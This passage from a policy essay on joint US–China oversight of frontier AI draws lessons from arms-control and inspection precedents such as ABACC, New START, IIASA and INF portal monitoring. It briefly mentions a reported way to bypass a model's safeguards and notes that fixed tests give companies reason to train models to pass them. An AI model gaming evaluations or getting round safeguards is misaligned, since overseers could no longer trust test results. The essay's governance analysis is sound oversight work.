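The UN Command declared the suspension on 31 May. North Korea and China offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if they could still send periodic inspection teams to the South, but the UN Command refused, according to Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea*. The teams in the South left their ports on 9 June, and those in the North followed within days. In June 1957 the UN Command renounced the ban on bringing in new weapons.

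The United States complained that equal seats on the commission had produced unequal results. The UN Command had submitted 1,969 reports on its combat equipment while the North submitted 162, and the two commission members friendly to the North used their votes to shield it. But the broken inspection system was also partly an excuse for leaving, because the United States wanted the commission gone so that it could modernise its forces in South Korea. A month before the weapons ban ended, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that atomic warheads would go there.

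The "provisional" suspension of 1956 has lasted seventy years. The commission still exists, and Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic documents series, describes its role since then as pure presence. Both sides came to value it after it stopped inspecting. A Swedish officer who served there in 1957 thought a neutral presence in what would be the first battle zone helped restrain any aggressor.

### Brazil and Argentina: a plan instead of a vote

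Brazil and Argentina competed for regional leadership for much of the twentieth century. Both had military governments until the 1980s, both built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection, and neither had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium further for use in a bomb.

Relations between Brazil and Argentina improved before joint inspections began. Presidents José Sarney and Raúl Alfonsín met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, and over the next few years they showed each other their enrichment plants. In November 1990 the two countries created a common system for accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. A July 1991 agreement established a permanent body to run the system, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and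 Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a four-member commission, with two members each from Argentina and Brazil, that sets guidelines and supervises a secretariat of six people from each country. The two most senior officials, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, swap jobs every year. Each country nominates inspectors, most of whom work in its nuclear industry and take time away for particular missions. They inspect the other country's plants. Inspectors who run similar equipment at home should be good at noticing when something looks wrong.

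In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced. It also made 61 visits to check that facilities matched their declared designs. Inspectors took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and relied on seals and cameras between visits. ABACC reported 119 inspections in 2025, with 98 inspectors available to cover 75 facilities.

The burden of inspection is far from equal. Argentina had twice as many facilities as Brazil in 2024, but Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 days that inspectors worked and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. This was partly because inspectors had to be at one Brazilian power station almost continuously from April to September while spent fuel was being moved. The United States and China might find this kind of imbalance harder to accept, but equal control of a board does not require equal numbers of inspections. It would make sense to inspect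 a country with six frontier developers more often than one with three.

The secretariat follows an annual verification plan and calls in the inspectors without needing the commission to approve each visit. Much of the detail is in a separate agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA, signed in December 1991. Twenty of its 98 articles concern inspections, according to the Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Because the rules are settled in advance, the commission has fewer chances to block anything. It must inform both governments of any anomaly, according to ABACC.

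The four-party agreement came into force in March 1994, and the IAEA now inspects alongside ABACC. Because the IAEA can reach its own conclusions, the two countries could not quietly agree to ignore a problem, and neither could keep a finding from the outside world by refusing to endorse it.

### Had the rivalry already faded?

A sceptic could say that ABACC succeeded because Brazil and Argentina no longer needed it. The Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* describes the agency as the result of confidence-building that the two countries' leaders had already carried out. Both countries had elected governments by 1985. Both also had the same reason to accept inspection, because they wanted to convince other countries that their programmes were peaceful without immediately joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

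The objection is largely right about how the agency began. There is no sign that joint inspection could have created the trust needed to set it up, and the agency seems never to have dealt with a serious breach. By that standard, the United States and China, which have agreed to a warning channel and a dialogue, are closer to where the agency's founding states were in 1985 than to where they were in 1991.

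It is less convincing as an explanation of why ABACC has lasted. Relations between the two governments have often been poor since then. Before he became president of Argentina in 2023, Javier Milei called Brazil's President Lula a corrupt communist, yet inspectors kept crossing the border. Hostility between presidents is much less dangerous than two armies preparing to fight, but it helps that individual inspections don't need the presidents' approval.

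### New START: a quota without a vote

New START, the 2011 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is a tougher test because the two countries were never friends in this sense. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without the other's vote. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, bombers or submarines, and up to eight at other declared sites.

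The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. Nine full years at the maximum rate would have come to 324, so they must have used almost the entire quota. Inspectors could visit missile bases but had no right to learn how a warhead worked, and the host could cover the warheads while the inspectors counted them.

The treaty did have a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which worked by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes it as handling questions about how to carry out the treaty. But each government judged for itself whether the other was complying. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying, because it had refused to reschedule inspections and had failed to meet for a session of the commission since October 2021. The US could make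 that finding without Russia's agreement, whereas in Korea the Swedes and Swiss could not get the supervisory commission to issue any finding unless the Poles and Czechoslovaks agreed.

Inspections stopped despite the quota. The pause for the pandemic had no agreed end date, and in August 2022 Russia halted inspections of its sites. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads and delivery systems, but neither could properly check the other's compliance any longer. The treaty expired in February 2026.

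A state can therefore block inspections under a quota by refusing to honour it, but this is harder to disguise than a vote against an inspection. The agreement gives each member of an equal board the power to vote no, and the member's government can always find a respectable reason for doing so. Turning away an inspector who has a right to enter breaks the agreement, and the rival state can then decide how to respond. The pandemic gave Russia an unusually good excuse for the first two years, so any future agreement should make a pause expire after a fixed period unless both sides renew it.

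### What the board should vote on

The harm from a two–two split on the board depends on the kind of decision. Deadlock is tolerable when it leaves last year's rules in force, but disastrous when it means that nobody inspects.

Changes to the rules are a sensible subject for a joint vote, because neither state would accept a new duty imposed by its rival or let the other's members rewrite the mandate. The budget can also be decided by joint vote, as long as the previous year's amount continues automatically when the members cannot agree.

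Even this default is riskier for AI oversight. If the institutes covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers found ways to train dangerous models with a tenth of that, a state could protect its companies by refusing to lower the threshold. The founding agreement could instead lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless three of the four members voted to keep it unchanged. The test questions would also need a way to change without a vote. Each state's experts could write half of them, within agreed subjects.

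Inspections and evaluations should be automatic. They could follow a routine schedule, like ABACC's annual plan, and each state could have a quota of extra visits to use when it is suspicious. The routine schedule would catch ordinary failures and give both staffs practice. The quota would deal with the case in the voting example, where a state knows what it is hiding.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has another way around a veto. Wasil and colleagues explain that a member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, to stop it.

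On a board with two members from each state, a three-quarters majority takes three votes, so neither state can reach it alone. If an inspection needs that majority to go ahead, either state can block it, but if the majority is needed to stop the inspection, either state can insist on it.

An unlimited right to demand inspections would let one state harass the other's companies, perhaps just before an important release, so the right would need a yearly cap. States may also be reluctant to use it. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because doing so amounts to a public accusation. An ordinary quota carries less stigma, since a state that uses all its visits every year accuses nobody in particular.

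Reports should not need a vote either. If the American and Chinese staff disagree about what a model did, each group should be able to send its own account to both governments, with the same test records attached. The Korean armistice allowed separate reports but gave them no standing, which removed most of their value. A joint conclusion would carry more weight, so the staff should try to reach one, but they should not delay sending the evidence if they can't agree.

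A board with equal seats has no good voting rule for its hardest decision, which is whether to let a company release a model. If each release needed three votes, China could hold up every American model, and the United States every Chinese one, for reasons unrelated to safety. If the board needed three votes to block a release, each state could protect its own companies.

The states could avoid a board vote by agreeing in advance that a certain test result triggers a fixed delay, for example 60 days in which the company must fix the problem and retake the test. That would give companies even more reason to train models specifically to pass the test. An institute with less power would only report the result, leaving each government to decide about its own companies. This seems the more likely starting point, though the rival could then only complain or retaliate.

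### Breaking a tie

Some disputes would remain, such as whether a particular visit falls within the rules. The scenario *AI 2040* sends such disputes to the two presidents, which is the simplest solution but turns a small technical argument into a contest of power between the two states.

An alternating chair with a casting vote would be fair on average. But if an American held the vote this year and a Chinese official next year, each government would want to delay its most awkward cases until its own year. ABACC's Secretary and Deputy alternate, but their job is to run the inspections, not to overrule the other country. Drawing lots for each dispute would be harder to exploit, although it is difficult to imagine either government explaining the result to its public.

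A neutral chair might help prevent deadlock. The former UN Command adviser whom Jonsson cites blames the Korean commission's troubles partly on the lack of a referee. The armistice did provide one for a separate commission, which took charge of prisoners who had not chosen to go home. That commission had the same four neutral countries as members, plus India as chairman and umpire, and decided by majority vote.

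But India's task was narrower than supervising an armistice. The commission was to vote on questions such as whether a particular prisoner's application to go home was valid. Its work was scheduled to take months, and because Indian troops guarded the camps, the detaining side could not simply keep the commission out. An umpire for twin institutes would have no such control over a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

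Neutral countries may also be reluctant to use a deciding vote. According to the Department of State, American officials in 1956 thought the Swiss and Swedes were too concerned about their neutrality to press the Communist side hard. When the Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn the UN Command a year later for dropping the ban on new weapons, the Swedes and Swiss answered that the matter was outside the commission's mandate. That was probably prudent, but a chair who declines to take sides in the most important disputes is of little use in breaking ties.

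Finding a neutral chair would be difficult as well. A country with the expertise to judge an AI evaluation is likely to depend on American chips, Chinese trade or both. If each state nominated its own neutral, as in Korea, the board would just have more members on each side. A chair would be most useful for settling limited, factual questions within a few days, such as whether an inspection team followed the agreed procedure. Neither state is likely to trust an outsider with broader decisions.

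An outside auditor would require less from the two governments. The IAEA has no vote on ABACC's commission and does not need one, because its own inspectors gather evidence at the same plants. A small team from other countries could watch a sample of the twin institutes' evaluations, repeat some of them, and publish a short verdict on whether the institutes had followed their own rules. The team could not give orders, but it would make it harder for one state to cause an inspection to fail and then blame the other.

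No existing body could easily fill that role for AI. Brazil and Argentina wanted the approval of other countries, which helped the IAEA. The United States and China might care less about such approval, and a new auditor would be one more group of foreigners asking for access to valuable models.

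## Host-state power, neutral ground and withdrawal

A board can vote to send an inspector to Beijing, but the Chinese government decides whether she gets a visa. The host government also controls the police, electricity and data cables that an institute depends on, and it can arrest its own citizens who work there. Local staff are the most at risk, because foreign colleagues in trouble can usually get help from their embassy and go home.

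The United States has used its control of visas against the United Nations, although it promised in 1947 to let people with UN business travel to the headquarters in New York. In 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. The UN could carry on because a debate can take place anywhere, whereas an AI oversight institute couldn't relocate the data centres it had to inspect.

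### What a headquarters agreement protects

In a headquarters agreement, a host promises to limit its own powers over an international body. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957), which covers the agency's seat in Vienna, is a fairly complete example. Austria's main promises are these:

- Austrian officials may not enter the premises on duty without the Director General's consent.
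- The agency's archives are inviolable wherever they are, so Austria may not search or seize them.
- Austria may not censor or intercept official messages, and the agency may send them in code or in sealed bags.
- Staff get visas free and as promptly as possible, and Austria may not expel anyone for their official work.
- If the electricity is cut off or under threat, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential departments.
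- Nobody can sue or prosecute staff for what they say, write or do in their official capacity, even after they leave the job.

These protections have limits. Austrian law still applies inside the building, except where the agency makes a regulation it needs for its work. Most staff have no immunity for a private crime, and the agency must waive immunity that would obstruct justice if it can do so without harming its interests. Austrian citizens on the staff have weaker guarantees than their foreign colleagues. They are guaranteed a few benefits, such as a salary free of income tax, but otherwise get only the protection that Austria accepts international law requires.

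Two clauses in Austria's agreement with the agency would suit twin institutes particularly well. If Austria and the agency disagree about whether an agency regulation overrides Austrian law, the regulation applies until three arbitrators decide, so Austria gains nothing by delaying the case. The agreement also applies whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the other state concerned.

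But the arbitrators cannot enforce their rulings, and the agreement works mainly because Austria wants to be a good host. The agency brings it prestige and business, and few of the agency's inspections concern Austria. The United States and China would each host the institute that checked its own companies, so each would have a constant incentive to hinder the institute's work.

An inviolable building is also less useful to inspectors than to diplomats, because the unreleased models and chips they need to inspect would be on company premises. The two governments would therefore need to agree on a separate right to enter those premises, and on protection for the notes and measurements that inspectors take away.

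### Neutral ground: the institute at Laxenburg

A better host might be a country with no stake in the findings. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the model for De Luca-Baratta's proposed AI institute, is in Laxenburg, near Vienna. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the idea for IIASA to President Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1966, where it was part of a policy of "bridge-building" towards the Soviet bloc. McDonald worked at the institute and drew mostly on American documents.

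Johnson chose McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, to explore the idea. Bundy's counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin. A crisis over Berlin kept the Soviet delegation away from the first planning meeting in June 1968. The invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later had no visible effect on the talks. The plan also survived a change of party in Washington. Secretary of State William Rogers reminded Nixon in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that he had commended the plan in October 1969 and asked for it to be funded.

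East Germany was the hardest problem, because Moscow wanted it included but the United States did not recognise it as a state. The negotiators got round this by having academies and similar bodies as members instead of governments, although governments would supply most of the money.

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who became the first director, later described how Bundy, Gvishiani and a few others settled much of the rest on a walk in the woods in 1969. The director would be American and the council chairman Soviet, and the institute would work in English, as Gvishiani suggested. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third of the dues and the other members would split the last third equally, so Bulgaria ended up paying as much as Japan.

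The negotiators first chose Britain as the host, but British-Soviet relations deteriorated sharply when Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. France then offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, but the French government needed a treaty to exempt the institute from tax, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign a treaty alongside East Germany. Austria could grant the exemption without a treaty, and its offer of a site at Laxenburg was cheaper. Twelve organisations signed the charter in London in October 1972.

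Each bloc had an effective veto on the council, but Raiffa could remember only one real vote, on the location. The members settled everything else by talking until they had a text they could all sign. Joint control of small matters caused more trouble. Each of Raiffa's cheques needed a second signature from his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, so a cheque for $50 could take three weeks. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a separate fund of $300,000, and he asked the council to approve his spending from it afterwards.

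### Spies, and the end of American funding

The founders tried to make the institute of little interest to spies. It did no confidential research, and the director hired the staff, which made it harder for a government to place an agent. In the first years the Soviet side limited his choice by submitting lists of candidates, but he could reject them all and ask for more names. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. According to McDonald, Raiffa tolerated colleagues who probably worked for intelligence services, which dismayed American officials. The suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own nationals.

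In 1981 a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home. By then the Reagan administration was in office and wanted to isolate the Soviet Union.

The American government stopped funding the institute in 1982. Its reasons during the dispute included other priorities, poor research, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and national security. The final letter from Reagan's science adviser also cited martial law in Poland, which had nothing to do with the institute's work. Congress examined the security claim and was not convinced that the facts supported it, but left the judgement to the president.

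The National Academy of Sciences, which had held the American membership, withdrew at the end of 1982. A private body, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, took over the membership the next day. It raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57% of its dues, while the Soviet member paid $1.92 million. Britain's Royal Society left. The Soviet Union nearly left too, because some officials saw no reason to pay when the American government did not. Gvishiani lobbied his new superior, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, that the Soviet Union should stay. White House support returned only after 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

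The institute owed its survival to features that twin institutes would lack. It had a dozen or more members, and McDonald thinks it would have been much less likely to last those seven years if the United States and the Soviet Union had been the only two. Its members were academies, so a private one could replace a public one, but no private academy could take over the American half of a body whose inspectors need legal powers. The institute also had a patient chairman in Gvishiani, who held the post from 1972 to 1987, according to SourceWatch's *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis*.

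IIASA still brings rivals together, with both the United States and China among its members, along with the Russian and Ukrainian academies of sciences. The National Academy of Sciences again holds the American seat, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*. But money is tight. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), IIASA describes staff contributions that helped to stabilise its finances, and welcomes China's decision to double its payments from 2026. The larger payments will also make the institute more dependent on China.

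### Is a research institute a precedent for oversight?

The institute at Laxenburg is mostly a poor precedent for AI oversight, because it inspected nothing and no member had to reveal what it wanted to hide. Its founders chose long-range subjects partly because governments were less likely to interfere with them. In 1974 Raiffa suggested inviting people involved in the Law of the Sea negotiations to spend a summer building models, for example of the economics of deep-sea mining. The council turned him down because it thought the subject too political, and it would not have lasted long if it had been responsible for weapons inspections.

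American security officials fought the institute for years, even though it had no secrets. One official recalled in 1989 that "fifty folks" from the Defense Department used to come to meetings to argue against it. To ease the officials' security concerns, the institute rearranged its computer links with other countries, had two experts from Bell Laboratories check its security, and clarified how American export rules applied to its equipment. An institute with access to unreleased AI models would face the same opposition, and officials would have much stronger grounds for it.

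Some of the arrangements would still be worth copying. Fixed-term contracts let a director let unsuitable staff go without a diplomatic dispute. A neutral country could also house the board's secretariat and a complete set of the test records while the inspectors worked in the United States and China. This would protect the institutes' records from either host.

### A rival's capital: the science centre in Moscow

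When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research. It opened in 1994 and supported tens of thousands of scientists over the following two decades.

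The founders ran the centre through a board that decided by consensus. Each proposal also needed the written consent of the state where the scientists would do the work, so Russia could block projects on its own territory. In return, Russia gave the centre unusual freedom for a foreign-funded body in Moscow. It provided the building and exempted the grants from tax. The centre could pay scientists directly and send auditors to check their work, even at institutes that had been closed to foreigners in Soviet times.

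The legal basis was weak because Russia's parliament never ratified the 1992 agreement, so the founders applied it provisionally from the end of 1993. This arrangement lasted as long as Russia needed the money. By 2010 Russia could pay its own scientists, and its security services had presumably always disliked the presence of foreign auditors. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal that August.

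Russia was entitled to leave on six months' notice, but it allowed existing projects to finish, and the Moscow office did not close until 2015. The centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan and continued with its other members. Even with such an orderly departure, it lost access to the country with most of the scientists it had been created for. If China asked an AI institute to leave, the institute could also move to Kazakhstan, but it would have few frontier models to inspect there.

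### Paired national offices: the Indus commission

India and Pakistan avoided the problem of a joint headquarters by having the two members of the Permanent Indus Commission each work from their own side of the border. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in three western ones. The commissioners exchange river data, are supposed to meet at least once a year, and may inspect the other country's river works. A commissioner visiting the other country has immunities like those of a national delegate to the UN.

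The commission outlasted the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999. It had no joint building to seize and no resident inspectors to expel, so its two offices could wait out each crisis and then resume work. The treaty also provides for outside experts and arbitrators to settle disputes that the commissioners can't.

The Permanent Indus Commission was already in trouble before 2025. Its last regular meeting appears to have been in May 2022, when India and Pakistan were arguing over two Indian hydroelectric plants and over who should judge the dispute. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced the next day that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up supporting cross-border terrorism.

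The treaty has no provision for abeyance and stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it. A court of arbitration ruled in June 2025 that India's announcement did not remove the court's jurisdiction, but India does not recognise that court. The treaty still appears to be in abeyance, and the commission is not doing its normal work. India passed on flood warnings in August 2025, but through its diplomatic mission in Islamabad rather than the commission. Pakistan therefore gets such information when India decides to send it.

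India and Pakistan had equal seats on the commission, but the western rivers reach Pakistan from Indian-controlled territory. India could therefore stop sharing data about them, and Pakistan had no comparable river on which to do the same.

### Do two sites hold each other hostage?

Twin institutes would seem to correct this imbalance. Each state would have power over the institute on its territory, so neither could close or raid the one at home without risking retaliation against the one abroad. Supporters could reasonably hope that this symmetry would protect both sites better than any headquarters agreement.

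Whether a state keeps the institute on its soil open depends on how much it gains from the arrangement each year and how long it expects the arrangement to last. Suppose a government values what it learns about its rival at 5 points a year and puts the burden of being inspected at home at 3, for a net gain of 2. It then wants to hide a forbidden training run, and closing the institute at home would be worth 10 points but would end the whole arrangement. If it expects the arrangement to last another ten years, it would lose 20 points by closing the institute, so it keeps it open. If it expects the arrangement to collapse within three years, it would lose at most 6, so it gains more by closing the institute now.

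More generally, the hostage works only when

(yearly benefit − yearly cost) × years expected > gain from closing.

This assumes that the rival is certain to retaliate, and it ignores that most people care less about later years. It still shows why confidence matters so much, because a rumour that one side is about to leave makes both expect the arrangement to end sooner, which gives each a reason to leave first.

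If a state loses more from being inspected than it gains from what it learns, the threat of retaliation will not deter it, because a rival that closed its own institute in response would be helping it. A state with a large technical lead might be in this position, since it would have more to hide and less to learn.

The risk of a raid also depends on what the host could gain. The institute near Beijing would mainly hold information about Chinese models, which the Chinese government could get from the companies anyway. The shared test questions and any copies of American results would be more valuable to it. Keeping duplicate records at both sites would therefore give each host something worth stealing. To reduce that risk, the copies could include scores and logs but leave out technical details of the models, or a third country could hold part of the decryption key.

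A host is more likely to close an institute than to raid it, and when each rival hosts one, a closure in one country can lead to a closure in the other. In July 2020 the United States ordered China to shut its consulate in Houston, accusing it of spying. Three days later China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu. In Korea, the inspection teams in the North left their ports within days of those in the South. In both cases the second closure was retaliation, and the first was not reversed.

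The embassies in Washington and Beijing stayed open, however. Rival states routinely expel each other's diplomats and bug each other's buildings, but they rarely close an embassy, because both sides rely on embassies for work they need done every week. New institutes would probably resemble consulates at first, useful but dispensable. They would become harder to close if each government came to rely on their findings, for example when deciding whether its own companies could safely slow down.

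The founding agreement could also let the two states respond to disputes with measures short of closure. If China refused visas to two American inspectors, the United States could exclude two Chinese ones, and the remaining staff would keep working. A six-month notice period, with inspections continuing, would make a sudden exit a clear breach. Russia's departure from the Moscow centre suggests that a government may well respect such a period when it isn't in a hurry, but a government hiding a dangerous training run would be in a hurry and might not.

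### American law and mixed staff

Mixed staff would face problems under both states' laws long before anyone closed an institute. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A Chinese inspector near Washington could therefore need an export licence to look at a colleague's work.

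In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to the models themselves. On 12 June the developer Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company switched off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

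The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could already find the minor software flaws it had seen demonstrated. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that the controls had previously focused on chips and the tools behind AI.

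If twin institutes had existed that day, the Chinese staff near Washington would have lost access to both models by the evening. If the institutes had been using the ordinary customer service, the American staff would have lost access too. The government suspected a flaw in a model's safeguards. A joint overseer ought to examine the model in that situation, but an American security official would be more reluctant to show it to a Chinese overseer than to almost anyone else.

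An agreement could exempt the institutes from such orders, and an American court might uphold the exemption. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the PLO's observer mission to the UN. The following year a federal judge refused to apply the law to the mission, because Congress had not clearly overridden the US agreement with the UN, and the government did not appeal. But Congress could override an agreement with China by saying so plainly. Immunities granted by executive order would be weaker still, since a later president could revoke them.

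American restrictions also apply to named organisations and individuals. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List. The academy, a member of the Chinese safety network CnAISDA, would be an obvious source of Chinese inspectors, but anyone who wants to send it goods, software or technology covered by the export rules now needs a licence.

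Sanctions can reach people on neutral ground too. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, freezing any American assets they had and barring Americans from doing business with them. The Netherlands was a willing host, but it could not make American banks or software companies keep the sanctioned officials as customers.

### Chinese law and mixed staff

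American inspectors in Beijing would face a different danger, because Chinese law gives officials broad discretion to decide afterwards what was secret. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the law to documents and data "related to national security and interests". The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. An unfavourable test result for a leading Chinese model could plausibly fall under either law.

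Chinese law would also complicate sending the result to Washington. Companies that want to export "important data" must first pass a government security assessment, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give locally stored data to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. If the board's American members represented a regulator, an ordinary monthly report on the Chinese government might need that government's approval.

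The risk to local staff is real. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees, who were released two years later. The firm's work resembles an AI inspector's job because both involve gathering information about Chinese companies for foreigners.

Americans may worry about the same employees for the opposite reason. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. However the law is applied in practice, American security officials would assume that a Chinese inspector near Washington had to report what she saw to Chinese intelligence if asked. Even an honest inspector might have no lawful way to refuse.

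Both governments could issue permissions in advance. The United States could license named inspectors to see specified kinds of information, and China could declare that sharing the same kinds of information with the board was neither a data export nor a leak of secrets. Each government would have to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing its permission. Permissions would be easier to grant if they covered a narrower range of information, and inspectors who only questioned a model would need access to far less than those who handled its weights.

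Foreign inspectors could also have full diplomatic status, so the host could expel but not arrest them. Local staff are harder to protect. China would have to promise not to prosecute its own citizens for telling Americans about Chinese AI, and the United States would have to make a similar promise to Americans who shared controlled information with Chinese colleagues. If the governments refused, each institute could leave the most sensitive work to its foreign inspectors, but that would exclude the local staff, who are the most likely to notice something odd about a local company.

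## Inspecting a rival without learning its secrets

An inspector has to see enough to tell whether the other side is keeping the rules, but the same access may reveal the other side's strengths. A tour of a Chinese data centre would help an American inspector check a limit on AI training, but it would also help the Pentagon judge how quickly China is catching up. If an inspection would reveal too much, the host won't allow it. In the late 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators partly avoided this problem by designing inspections that checked one thing and revealed little else.

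### Two factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A plant in the closed city of Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the Soviet SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister, while the Soviet Union wanted them to learn as little as possible about the SS-25, one of its most modern missiles.

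The solution was to keep the inspectors outside the plant. From July 1988 each side could station up to 30 people at one of the other's factories, with the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not go in. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, sets out what happened at the gate:

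1. The host declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left. If it was too small or too light, it went on its way.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly held no missile, the host had to prove this for anything inside that was large enough to be one.
4. If the vehicle did hold a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents, using equipment that stayed outside the canister.
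5. Eight times a year, inspectors could have a canister opened and look at the missile inside.

The imaging caused the most trouble. The United States had installed a large X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure the second stage of each missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised concerns in February 1990 about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The concern about the tapes was reasonable, because an X-ray image of a missile could show much more than the length of one stage.

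On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. It sat in a building in the American compound for eight days, until the Soviets announced that they were moving it out. The American commander then used his right to have the canister opened. Two more railcars left without a scan that day, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedure, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. It helped that the inspectors could check the missile by having its canister opened while the scanner was in dispute.

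The Soviet inspectors at Magna had less to find. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States offered it largely for reciprocity. But it was a working private factory, with 400 to 500 vehicles coming and going each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American general in charge promised the local press that escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more". The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine there.

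Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after 13 years. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, but without the X-rays. They recorded a unique identifier on each missile that left, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. This was probably because START limited the number of missiles, so inspectors mainly needed to count them.

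Gate monitoring would work badly for AI models. A missile has to leave the factory by road or rail before an army can use it. Model weights can leave through a network cable, and customers can use a model that never leaves the data centre. Chips are more like missiles, because someone has to carry them into the data centre.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed an older dispute over compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides said they were complying, but neither had ratified the treaty. During the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on measurements that American scientists had to make from outside the Soviet Union.

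They used seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion sends through the Earth. Instruments around the world recorded the size of the waves, and scientists turned this into an estimate of the explosion's yield with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the local rock

The constants A and B in the formula for estimating a bomb's yield from its seismic waves came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves travel better under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there and its estimated yield is too high. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

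Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, blame the accusations on the choice of correction. In 1977 a scientific panel for the US Air Force agreed that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. This made legal tests more likely to look illegal.

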